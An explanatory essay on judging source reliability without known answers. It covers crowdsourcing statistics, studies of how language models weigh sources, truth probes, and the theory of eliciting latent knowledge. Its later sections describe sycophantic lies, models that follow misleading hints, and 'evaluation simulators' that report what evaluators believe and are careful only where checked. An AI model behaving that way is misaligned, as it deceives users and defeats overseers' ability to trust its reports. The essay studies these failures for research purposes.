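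Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for such problems in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to estimate patients' true responses from the recorded answers. Their method allows more than two possible answers and gives each source a confusion matrix, a table of how often the source gives each answer for each true answer. A doctor who overlooks a disease far more often than she imagines one has a lopsided matrix, which a single accuracy figure would hide. The method alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the sources:

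1. Start with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the current guess as correct, and use it to estimate each source's confusion matrix and how common each answer is.
3. Use Bayes's rule and those estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now with probabilities in place of the initial guess, until the numbers stop changing.

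Step 3 can differ a good deal from a majority vote. If yes and no are equally common, and B and C answer yes while A answers no, the odds of yes are (0.8/0.2) × (0.7/0.3) / (0.9/0.1), or about 1.04 to 1. The two yes answers barely outweigh A's no because A is more accurate than either B or C. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method for combining labels from several language models when researchers suspect that each model has its own bias.

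The procedure can stop before it finds the best estimates. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022), which uses the procedure to combine programs that detect seizures in newborns, notes that it finds a local maximum of the likelihood. No small change to the estimates would fit the data better, though a very different set might. Dawid and Skene also had no proof that the sources' answers determine their accuracies. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) credits later researchers with such proofs, including one for yes-or-no questions that every source answers.

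Computer scientists have applied the same idea to the web under the name truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) defines this as combining conflicting information by estimating the reliability of each source. In 2015, Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google reported using such a method on 2.8 billion facts extracted from web pages to estimate how trustworthy 119 million pages were. These methods are hard to evaluate because the correct answers are generally known for less than 10 percent of a data set, according to *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), an experimental comparison.

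### What agreement cannot reveal

The calculation for A gave a² = 0.64, so a could be either 0.8 or −0.8. If A, B and C were right only 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time, every agreement score would be the same as before. The scores therefore can't show whether the sources are all mostly right or all mostly wrong, and collecting more answers would not help. Contrast-consistent search could not distinguish truth from falsehood because of the same ambiguity.

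Researchers resolve this ambiguity with an outside premise. Starting from the majority vote assumes that most sources are usually right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) made the assumption explicit when it used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the labels that two language models gave to code comments. The starting values came from 400 human labels, and the prior gave a correct label four times the weight of each kind of error. These additions probably mattered a great deal with only two classifiers, because in the yes-or-no case two sources don't even determine the size of a.

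Copying causes a different error. Suppose C copies all its answers from B. B and C now agree on everything and have a score of 1, while A has a score of 0.48 with each of them. The calculation gives

a² for A = 0.48 × 0.48 / 1 = 0.23, so a = 0.48 and A's accuracy appears to be 0.74.

a² for B = 0.48 × 1 / 0.48 = 1, so B's accuracy appears to be 1, and so does C's.

A, the best source, now seems the worst, and B and C look perfect. A reader who believed these estimates would follow B and C whenever they disagreed with A, and would be right 80 percent of the time instead of the 90 percent from following A alone. A fourth source, D, independent of the others, would expose the problem, because the calculation with A, B and D would again give 0.9 for A and contradict the earlier result.

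Shared mistakes are another sign of copying, and Dong and colleagues based a 2009 detection method on them. If a question has 50 equally likely wrong answers and two independent sources each err 20 percent of the time, they will give the same wrong answer on only 0.2 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.08 percent of questions. A copyist repeats all the original's mistakes, so even a few shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying. But someone has to know that the shared answers are wrong, and in the example above B and C appear to make no mistakes.

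Sources can also err together without copying, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose all three sources always answer the easy half of a list correctly and guess on the hard half. Each is right 75 percent of the time. Every pair has a score of 1 on the easy questions and 0 on the hard ones, or 0.5 overall, so a² is estimated at 0.5 and each source appears to be 85 percent accurate. An extension called GLAD gives each source an ability α and each question an ease β, and sets the probability of a correct label to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A source with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time on a question with an ease of 1, but only 55 percent on one with an ease of 0.1. GLAD corrects for difficulty but not for misconceptions that sources share, and language models trained on much the same text may well share many.

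### Hume and Reid on testimony

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether trust in testimony needs independent support. David Hume argued in 1748 that it does, because people's only reason to believe a witness is their experience that witnesses' reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. He argued that if trust came from experience, it would be weakest in children, who have the least experience, but it is strongest in them. Reid held that testimony deserves belief unless there is a reason to doubt it.

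The three-source example suggests that a common objection to Hume, that nobody has personally checked more than a tiny fraction of what they have been told, may matter less than it seems. Agreement alone narrows A's accuracy to two possibilities, 0.9 and 0.1. If the learner checks one of A's claims and finds it true, the likelihood ratio is 9 in favor of 0.9, and a second true claim raises it to 81. A learner that starts with no trust in its sources therefore needs only a few checks of its own to find out which of the two possible sets of source accuracies is correct.

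But this defence of Hume assumes that the sources are independent, and a learner usually has to take somebody's word for that too. Reid's view avoids the problem by starting with trust, but it gives no reason to trust one source more than another until they conflict. It also fits human witnesses better than websites, because a learner can't assume that a website has a natural tendency to tell the truth.

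### Learning from training data which source to trust

A language model in training receives no instructions about its sources, but some sources agree with the rest of the data better than others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random tags to test whether this difference is enough for a model to learn which sources to trust. They first released the work in 2023 and published a revised version in 2024.

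The researchers used a model called Pythia, with 2.8 billion weights, and six questions about each of 4,000 famous people. The tagged texts were short definitions such as "[tag] xyz Cleopatra". In the first stage of fine-tuning, the bad tag marked definitions that were inconsistent with the answers to the questions. For example, a definition might link an alias to Socrates while the answers described someone who had lived in the UK. In the second stage, the model learned more from definitions with the good tag than from those with the bad one. This stage had no questions, so the difference would not have improved the model's training predictions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning because ordinary training had changed how the model learned afterwards, although nobody had designed it to do that.

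The strength of the effect depended on how informative the tags were. When both tags accompanied consistent definitions half the time, the model ignored them. When each tag correctly indicated consistency or inconsistency 95 percent of the time, the model relied on it more than on the evidence about the particular alias. It absorbed false definitions with the good tag more than true ones with the bad tag.

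Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights and grew with model size, perhaps because the test requires facts about the people that small models often haven't learned. The effect also appeared in three other language models, in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number game, and in a network that classified images. It disappeared when the definition put the person's name before the alias, and it weakened when the model processed more examples at a time.

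The researchers also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen before. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. If the model had simply learned to trust the reliable tag, it should have done worse with the new one. This test is better evidence that the model learned to discount the unreliable tag than that it learned to trust the reliable one. The researchers could not explain the result, which went away when they trained on the data from both stages at once.

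They also trained probes on the model's activations to detect which tag had accompanied an alias. With the usual word order, the probes did no better than chance. The model apparently learned more from one source than from another without storing each claim with its source in a form a simple probe could read.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) credits Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) with a similar result, and explains both results as the model inferring that one source is reliable and the other isn't, because that makes its training data easier to predict. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that they could not have predicted their results just from the idea that the model learned a meaning for each tag. They also used only artificial data. On real data, the same mechanism could favour the wrong source, because it depends only on agreement with the other texts. The researchers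 mention conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which may be widespread enough to support one another.

### Source labels in pretraining

Most pretraining data has no tags, but web pages have addresses that could serve the same purpose. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li showed that putting a fixed string in front of useful training documents makes a model better at answering questions about them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that "useful" here depends on how often a subject comes up, not on agreement with other data.

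In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this on ordinary web text. For the first 90 percent of training, they put the name of the website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. For the last 10 percent they left it out, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests. A model trained without the website names scored 55.7 percent with the same data, and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent. They ran each experiment only once, but found gains with models of four sizes and with three collections of web text.

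Users can also add a label to a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 percent without a label, 60.9 percent with the address of a trivia website, and 53.6 percent with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. Even made-up addresses helped on average if they suited the task.

Gao and colleagues conclude from tests with scrambled addresses and topic labels that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The evidence favours this explanation of the gains, which is simpler than supposing that the model had learned which websites to believe. The model can use a label to predict what sort of text will follow. Wikipedia's label makes encyclopaedic text more probable, and such text is usually accurate, but a website that was consistently wrong would form an equally good group. A made-up address has no record of accuracy, so its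 effect can only come from what its name suggests.

Later work suggests the same. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while labels for topic or educational quality did not noticeably speed up learning. If the gains came from judging reliability, one would expect quality scores to help more than addresses, since they are closer to a judgement of reliability. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers knew. Training with labels helped when prompts were long, but when prompts were short and had no label, it made the model worse at working out what kind of text it was reading.

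### How models use what they know about a source

A model that can tell good sources from bad ones must also act on the difference. *The SMeL Test* measured whether models do this, using invented documents in the style of sources ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to unattributed conspiratorial rants. Each document gave facts about a fictional government agency, crime or natural disaster, so the models could not already know the answers.

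The models also had to write a summary without using anything from the bad source, in addition to the earlier tasks of ignoring a bad source and choosing between two contradictory ones. The table shows how often three models failed when the bad source was a rant and the good one, if there was one, was *Britannica*.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the bad source | 99.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
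| Resolve a contradiction | 11.2% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Write a summary | 20.5% | 8.0% | 42.2% |

The researchers report that all the models they tested could correctly identify the better sources. But Gemini began one summary by noting that fan fiction is not a factual source, and later included a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction. o3 resolved contradictions almost perfectly, but still repeated the rant whenever nothing contradicted it. It seems to have used reliability to choose between answers, but not to decide whether to give one at all. Newer models have replaced all three, so the percentages are out of date, but the newer models may still identify a source as unreliable and use it anyway.

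A model can also base its trust on cues other than accuracy. Schuster and colleagues found that models preferred the more popular of two sources of the same type. Popularity may correlate with accuracy, but it makes a source more likely to be copied. Kim, Kim and Thorne (*From Evidence to Belief*, 2025) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, science questions along with evidence that always contained the correct answer. They attributed the evidence to either a reputable authority or an anonymous post. Both models stated higher confidence when the source was reputable, but they were not always more accurate.

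*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, October 2026) compared models directly with Bayes's rule. The researchers took multiple-choice questions with four options and added a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", where X was correct on some questions and wrong on others. They tested three small reasoning models on 800 questions each, sampling each model's answer hundreds of times with and without the hint, and measured how much the hint changed the odds of the model answering X. On average, a professor's hint multiplied the odds by about 47 in Qwen 3.5 and 31 in Gemma 4. A hint from "my dog" still multiplied them by about 11 in Qwen, which wrote in one response that it had to trust the dog's intuition, and by about 8 in Gemma.

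The researchers then told Qwen and Gemma how accurate the source was. If a predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint has a likelihood ratio of r / ((1 − r)/3), or 3r/(1 − r). A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time does no better than chance, so its hint should not change the model's odds. If it is right less often than that, a hint for X should make X less probable. The table compares this ratio with the average factor by which each model's odds changed.

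| Stated accuracy | Bayes's rule | Qwen 3.5 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 27.1 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54.0 | 6.8 |

Gemma responded almost identically to a predictor that was nearly always wrong and to one that was right three times out of four. Qwen was close to the correct value at 95 percent, but it also became much more confident in an answer from a source described as never right. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the odds of the hinted answer still rose by an average factor of about 1.6 in both models. A warning not to rely on a retrieved excerpt reduced the excerpt's influence but didn't remove it.

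Both models could treat a hint as evidence against an answer. After the hint "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)", the odds of X fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to turn a stated accuracy into the right amount of evidence.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. They trained a very small model on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It then followed the useless source too, though less strongly. Human ratings might have a similar effect on a model if raters like answers that agree with them. The researchers don't claim to have shown this happened to Qwen or Gemma. All their models had between two and four billion weights, and models that are much larger may behave differently.

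### Does a good record extend to claims nobody can check?

All these methods estimate how often a source is right, but a reader mostly needs that number for claims that nobody can check. Suppose a source could be one of three types:

- careful throughout, and right 95 percent of the time (prior probability 0.4)
- careful only about claims that people can check, where it is right 95 percent of the time, and right 60 percent of the time elsewhere (0.1)
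- careless throughout, and right 60 percent of the time (0.5)

Before any checks, the source's expected accuracy on uncheckable claims is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 74 percent. If 20 of its checkable claims are then checked and all are true, carelessness is practically ruled out, because a careful source is (0.95/0.6)²⁰, or nearly 10,000, times as likely as a careless one to produce that record. The record also raises expected accuracy on uncheckable claims to 88 percent, which is a useful increase.

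But the estimate stops at 88 percent. A source that is careful throughout would produce the same record as one that is careful only where people can check, so another thousand successes would leave the odds between them at 4 to 1. A reader who started out more suspicious would remain so. This is the same underdetermination as before, but about the source rather than the subject.

Checks that a source did not expect can distinguish a reliable source from a selectively careful one, and a record of them is much stronger evidence than a longer record of routine checks. An archive may open after 50 years, a new instrument may measure what people could once only guess, or an auditor may randomly pick claims that the source thought nobody would examine. The selectively careful source is right about such claims only 60 percent of the time. If ten of them are checked and all are true, the likelihood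 ratio is about 99, which raises the odds that the source is reliable from 4 to 1 to nearly 400 to 1.

Surprise checks help with a source that is more careful when it expects to be checked, but an honest source may still be worse at some subjects than others. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that experts' intuitions are trustworthy only in fields that are regular enough to learn and give good feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Someone whose claims nobody can check never gets corrected, so they are less likely to be accurate on the subjects where readers have to rely on them.

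The agreement scores offer one more test, because a reader can calculate them without an answer key, even for uncheckable claims. If A, B and C are as accurate and independent on those claims as on checkable ones, their scores should again be close to 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The checkable claims have already shown that the sources are usually right. Lower scores would mean that at least one source had become less accurate. Unchanged scores would be encouraging but not conclusive, because copying raises the scores and could hide a fall in accuracy, and sources have more reason to copy one another when they can't check a claim themselves.

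## Carrying standards from checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Trusting a source on claims nobody can check because it has been right about others is one case of a more general approach. A learner could study questions with known answers, learn what distinguishes the true answers from the false ones, and apply the same standard to questions without known answers. Doctors do something like this when they learn from confirmed diagnoses which symptoms matter, then rely on those symptoms in a patient whose disease no test can confirm. This approach assumes that whatever distinguished true answers in the checked cases also distinguishes them in the uncheckable ones.

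### What a perfect record leaves open

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), a salesman points out that everyone who withdrew money from a fund after two years got back 144 percent of what they had put in, a gain of 20 percent a year. He calls it purely empirical to predict the same return for the next investors. Another character replies that two theories fit the record. The manager may be investing well, or he may be paying earlier investors with later investors' money. His honesty is a latent variable, and nobody has observed whether he is honest or scheming.

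Suppose that only one in 21 funds promising such returns earns them, so the odds against this one are 20 to 1. Suppose also that a fraudulent fund has a 70 percent chance of paying out for two years before it collapses. Two years of payments then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and lower the odds against the fund only to 14 to 1. More satisfied investors would not change these odds, because a fraud that survived would have paid them all. The useful evidence comes from outside the payment record, such as how hard it is to earn a steady 20 percent.

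Yudkowsky accepts that it is sometimes right to simply expect a past record to continue. Physicists have measured the same mass for the electron for a century. They know of no smaller parts inside it and have no other relevant evidence, so they should expect the same mass next year.

Some readers thought the dialogue too dismissive of simple rules. One replied that such rules work well if their sampling assumptions hold. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave the earlier probability of 0.99 that the next object would pass after 99 had passed, assumes that past and future cases are random draws from the same population. Machine learning usually makes the same assumption about its training data, often successfully. Another reader argued that a real empiricist would look at everyone who has ever offered such returns, most of whom were frauds. That gives the right answer without any theory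 of the manager's mind, but someone still has to choose the comparison group.

Yudkowsky's real target was the argument that more capable AI systems will behave well because current ones mostly do. One reviewer looked for people making this argument in 2024 and found none, so the salesman may not represent many real opponents. The point about sampling still applies to uncheckable questions. They differ from other questions in whatever makes them uncheckable, such as their difficulty or their dependence on someone's hidden motives, so they are not a random sample of all questions. A learner therefore needs some other reason to expect its standard to carry over to them.

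### Rules that keep working when the domain changes

One reason to trust a standard on uncheckable questions would be that it has already carried over between checkable domains several times. If a rule is equally accurate in many domains that differ in other ways, it is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) connects this idea with causes. Rainfall helps predict a grain harvest, and so does the autumn price of grain, because a poor harvest drives the price up. If the government fixes the price, the price no longer predicts the harvest, but rainfall still does. More generally, a prediction based on the causes of an outcome keeps working when someone intervenes on anything except the outcome itself, while a prediction based on the outcome's effects may fail.

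The method tries every set of possible predictors and keeps those that predict equally well in all the available settings. The true set of causes is very likely to be among them, so a predictor that appears in every surviving set is probably a cause. If the settings are too similar, many sets survive, and if those sets have no predictor in common, the method doesn't identify any causes.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) adapts the idea to neural networks, whose inputs are often pixels rather than named quantities such as rainfall. Its best-known test uses coloured images of handwritten digits. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which reuses the test, describes how to make the images:

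1. Label each digit from 0 to 4 as low and each digit from 5 to 9 as high.
2. Switch 25 percent of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape indicates its final label only 75 percent of the time.
3. Colour each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the final label 80 percent of the time in one training set, 90 percent in another, and 10 percent in the test set.

The table shows how often two simple rules give the right label.

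| Rule | First training set | Second training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Colour is the better predictor throughout training, so even a learner that could detect both features would do best on the training data by following colour whenever the two disagreed. Ordinary training minimises the average error on that data, and the resulting network classified mainly by colour and did worse than chance on the test set.

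The only sign in the training data that colour is unreliable is that its accuracy is 80 percent in one training set and 90 percent in the other. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every training set. Colour has no such classifier, because the right level of confidence differs between the two sets. For shape, the right level is 75 percent in both.

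In practice, the method adds a penalty to the training error. Suppose a rule gives its preferred label a probability p, with log-odds s = ln(p/(1 − p)), and is right with frequency q in a particular training set. The penalty depends on how fast the error in that set would change if someone scaled the log-odds slightly up or down. For this simple kind of rule it is

penalty = (s × (p − q))².

A colour rule with p = 0.85 has s ≈ 1.73, so its penalty in each training set is (1.73 × 0.05)², about 0.0075. A shape rule with p = 0.75 has no penalty. But the colour rule has a lower average error, 0.42 against 0.56 on the usual logarithmic scale, so the shape rule scores better only if the penalty is multiplied by at least 19. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original experiment used a multiplier of about 91,000, found by a random search over 50 trials.

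*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent attempt to reproduce the result, reports accuracy above 70 percent in training and above 60 percent in the test, and describes these figures as close to the original values. A perfect shape rule would score 75 percent in both.

### Why a stable rule can still be wrong

The method works here because the misleading feature happens to change between the training sets. Suppose each image also has a border, which agrees with the label 90 percent of the time in the first set and 80 percent in the second, independently of the colour once the label is fixed. Another rule would follow the colour and border when they indicate the same label, and guess otherwise. In both sets, they indicate the same label on 74 percent of the images (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and that label is right in 72 of every 74 cases. The rule is therefore right 85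 percent of the time in both sets, so an invariance test would rank it above shape. If colour and border each agreed with the label only 10 percent of the time in the test set, the rule would be right 10 percent of the time.

A third training set with different percentages would probably expose this rule, but the method may need more training sets as the number of accidental features grows. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng, 2026) cites an earlier theoretical analysis that traced the method's failures to the number of accidental features and the number of training sets.

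Experiments have also raised doubts about invariant risk minimization. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of the method could fail even on variations of the coloured digits, most clearly when colour was the stable feature instead of shape. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that its performance can drop sharply when the accidental correlation is strong. In the independent reproduction, results varied with the random starting point. When the penalty was too large, the network often gave the same output for every image, which is perfectly invariant but 50 percent accurate.

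It is hard to choose the right size for the penalty without known answers from the new domain. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the results since then discouraging. Well-tuned ordinary training has outperformed many of the specialised methods on image benchmarks, and one theoretical result implies that, under common assumptions, no method can do fundamentally better. Researchers still use invariant risk minimisation as a baseline, as in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026). Cheng notes that such methods were mostly meant for classifying images and tables, and tries to apply the idea to language models.

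Invariance across domains is more useful for rejecting rules than for accepting them. If a rule's reliability varies between known domains, a system has little reason to rely on it in an unknown one. But a rule that has been stable so far may depend on something all the known domains share, such as people being able to check the answers.

### Truth probes in new domains

With language models, researchers can test how far a standard of truth carries over by training a probe on statements about one subject and testing it on another. The probe is usually a direction in the model's activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

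In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on the negations of those statements. A probe succeeded on a topic if it ranked a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time, which is a low standard. The probes failed on all six topics in a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They succeeded on four topics in a newer model with 8 billion weights, and on all six in the most capable model, which had 70 billion weights and further training to follow instructions.

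Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, gave a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 a much broader test. They collected statements of five kinds, half of them false in each of the first four:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water at sea level
- logical, such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
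- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, such as whether it is wrong to tell a jury the correct information

A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers then tested the probes on two unusual kinds of lie. To get sycophantic lies, they asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user who claimed to be an expert had stated a preferred answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would now expect false statements, so the researchers counted true ones as lies.

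Probes trained on other data did little better than guessing on both kinds, ranking an honest answer above a lie only about 55 percent of the time. But one probe trained on all the domains together did about as well in each domain as the best probe for that domain. So the activations contain directions that separate honest answers from lies in all these domains, although training on one domain did not find them. After removing the most general directions, the researchers also found others that worked almost perfectly for one kind of statement and no better than chance for the rest. They conclude that a model has truth directions at every level of generality.

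This helps researchers detect kinds of lie they already know about, but it helps less with uncheckable questions. The joint probe could detect sycophantic lies only because its training data included labelled examples of them. The same problem limits the researchers' measure of similarity between probes, which explained 98 percent of the variation in how well the probes carried over. The measure compares the directions of two probes and gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot. Using it for a new domain would require a probe trained on that domain, and therefore known answers from it.

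Some of the sycophantic lies may also not have been lies, because the model may have come to represent its new answer as true. In that case, a probe for what the model represents as true should not detect a lie. A physics professor's support for answer A is some evidence for A, and the model changed its answer more often when it had been less confident. The researchers got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or only those it had answered confidently, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

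Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant. They trained probes on all the kinds of statement except the ethical ones and tested them on sycophantic lies. In Llama models with 70 and 8 billion weights, the probes ranked pairs correctly 74 percent of the time before post-training, but only 62 and 59 percent of the time, respectively, after it. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers restricted the probes more strongly. The researchers suggest that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. It also means that evidence about a probe from one version of a model may not apply to the next.

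A direction that separates true statements from false ones may also have no role in producing the model's answers. In the 8-billion-weight model, most of the narrow directions raised the probability of a correct answer relative to a wrong one when added to the activations, but the general direction lowered it. The effects were small and the test covered only factual questions, but the general direction may be more useful for detecting falsehoods than for preventing them.

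### Allowing for "neither true nor false"

Most probes classify every statement as true or false, which is a poor design when the model has learned nothing about the subject. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third category in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in 2025). They call a statement true for a model if what the model has learned supports it strongly enough, and false if what the model has learned supports its negation strongly enough. All other statements belong to the third category.

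They tested 16 models with between 3 and 14 billion weights on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Each statement was true, false or "neither". For the "neither" statements they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned about. They trained a separate probe to distinguish each category from the other two, then combined the three scores into probabilities. Most earlier probes used only the activations at the end of a statement, but this method considers every token, because a sentence such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false only at the word "Latvia".

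Ordinary probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even after the researchers gave them a way to abstain. The new probe was more accurate, including on datasets it had not been trained on. The directions for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, so a statement can score low for truth without scoring high for falsehood.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also use conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set contains the correct label with a probability the user chooses in advance. But this guarantee requires the new statements to be like a random sample from the same population as the labelled ones used for calibration. Laplace's rule depends on the same assumption, which fails for the same reason when the new domain has no known answers.

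The invented names are another weakness. Most uncheckable questions use familiar words, and a probe that has only learned to recognise strange names would miss them. The political value judgements that Canavan and colleagues used would be a harder test. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that researchers still need to confirm that invented names are a good substitute for real gaps in a model's knowledge.

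### From inaccessible information to latent knowledge

Developers could also train a model to report the truth, instead of reading it from the model's activations. In his 2020 post *Inaccessible Information*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained why this is difficult. Developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say next because they can check its predictions against what she says. The model may make these predictions partly by representing what she is thinking, but developers can't train it to report her thoughts in the same way because they have nothing to check the reports against.

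Christiano called information accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on checkable questions would also learn to provide it. The second route, if it worked, would carry standards from checkable questions to uncheckable ones through training. But a model could do equally well in training by giving whatever answers would satisfy the people checking them. Christiano also worried that, because much of what people care about is inaccessible, systems that pursue easily measured goals, such as money or influence, might outperform systems meant to help people with what is harder to measure. He explained what makes some information hard to get, but offered no reliable method for getting it.

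In 2021 Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned this into the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the people asking can't observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem formally and proves that a large class of training methods can't be guaranteed to solve it.

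The main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. The system and its developers see the same reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so the developers can reward it for stating the reported temperature correctly. But the reports don't mention sunshine. The system may be able to infer whether the sun was shining, because sunshine affects the measurements, but the developers can't check its answer directly, so they can only reward it for agreeing with their own best guess.

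Friedl and colleagues describe such situations with causal diagrams, whose arrows run from causes to effects and from information to the decisions that use it. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward because sunshine is latent for the developers. A system is robustly capable if its answers get the highest expected reward after any change to its surroundings. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always reads zero, while the developers check answers against another weather station. A robustly capable system that learned of the fault would stop repeating the gauge's reading and infer the wind from the other measurements.

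An answer is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable, even if that value is false. A football referee who relies on assistants who are right 99 percent of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and true answers coincide if the system is capable enough and its information determines the answer. In that case, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty wherever the developers know the truth.

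### An honest reporter and a simulator of the evaluator

However, another kind of system can earn the same reward. Friedl and colleagues call it an evaluation simulator because it outputs what the evaluator would believe. Their example is a program that checks code for errors, but an evaluation simulator works the same way for weather.

Suppose the developers assume that every dry day is sunny, which is true in the region where they train the system. Later the system receives reports from a coast where some dry days are foggy, and it can recognise the foggy days from their temperature pattern.

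| | Dry day in training | Dry, foggy day later |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Sunny | Not sunny |
| Developers' best guess | Sunny | Sunny |
| Honest reporter's answer | Sunny | Not sunny |
| Simulator's answer | Sunny | Sunny |

Both systems earn the full reward on every day of training, so their records have a likelihood ratio of 1. The simulator gives a false answer on the foggy day even though it has the information to give the true one. The proof generalises this example:

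1. Compare two goals, giving the answer that is most probably true and giving the answer the evaluator believes.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals there.
3. If the evaluator makes a mistake in some situation outside training, different behaviour is best for each goal in that situation.
4. A training method that is indifferent between systems with perfect behaviour in training may therefore produce the simulator.

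Friedl and colleagues also prove a stronger result for evaluators that make predictable mistakes during training. Suppose 5 percent of the training days are dry and foggy, and the developers call them sunny. An honest reporter that recognises the fog earns 95 percent of the possible reward, while the simulator earns all of it. Every robustly capable system will therefore be a simulator. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a system can't increase its reward by predicting them.

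### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

Several of the assumptions make the problem easier than it would be in practice. The system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so "sunshine" means the same to both. The system is never wrong about what it observes. The evaluator has an accurate model of the world and honestly gives its best guess. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make honesty harder to guarantee.

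The most important assumption is indifference. Real training methods have inductive biases, so they may be much more likely to produce one kind of system than the other. If 999 out of 1,000 training runs produced an honest reporter, the theorem would still hold, because it rules out only certainty. The word "impossibility" in the title is therefore easy to misread. The theorem shows that behaviour alone can't establish which kind of system training has produced, but not which kind is more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about preferences has the same limit.

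Christiano, Cotra and Xu had already considered ways of favouring the honest reporter. One was to penalise complexity, since a system that simulates a human evaluator needs a model of that person as well as its own beliefs. But they pointed out that an honest reporter needs a translation from the system's way of representing the world into human terms. If the two are very different, the translation may be more complicated than a model of the evaluator, and the penalty would favour the simulator.

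Developers could also use feedback that depends on the system's activations as well as its answers. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of feedback, which Friedl and colleagues name as a direction for future work. It would require a way to recognise honesty in the activations. A probe trained on checkable statements may have found what the model represents as true or what it predicts people would consider true, and the training data can't show which because the two agree on every example. The experiments on sycophantic lies and on easy-to-hard generalisation give some evidence of how often such a probe carries over to other questions, but they can't test it on questions that remain uncheckable.

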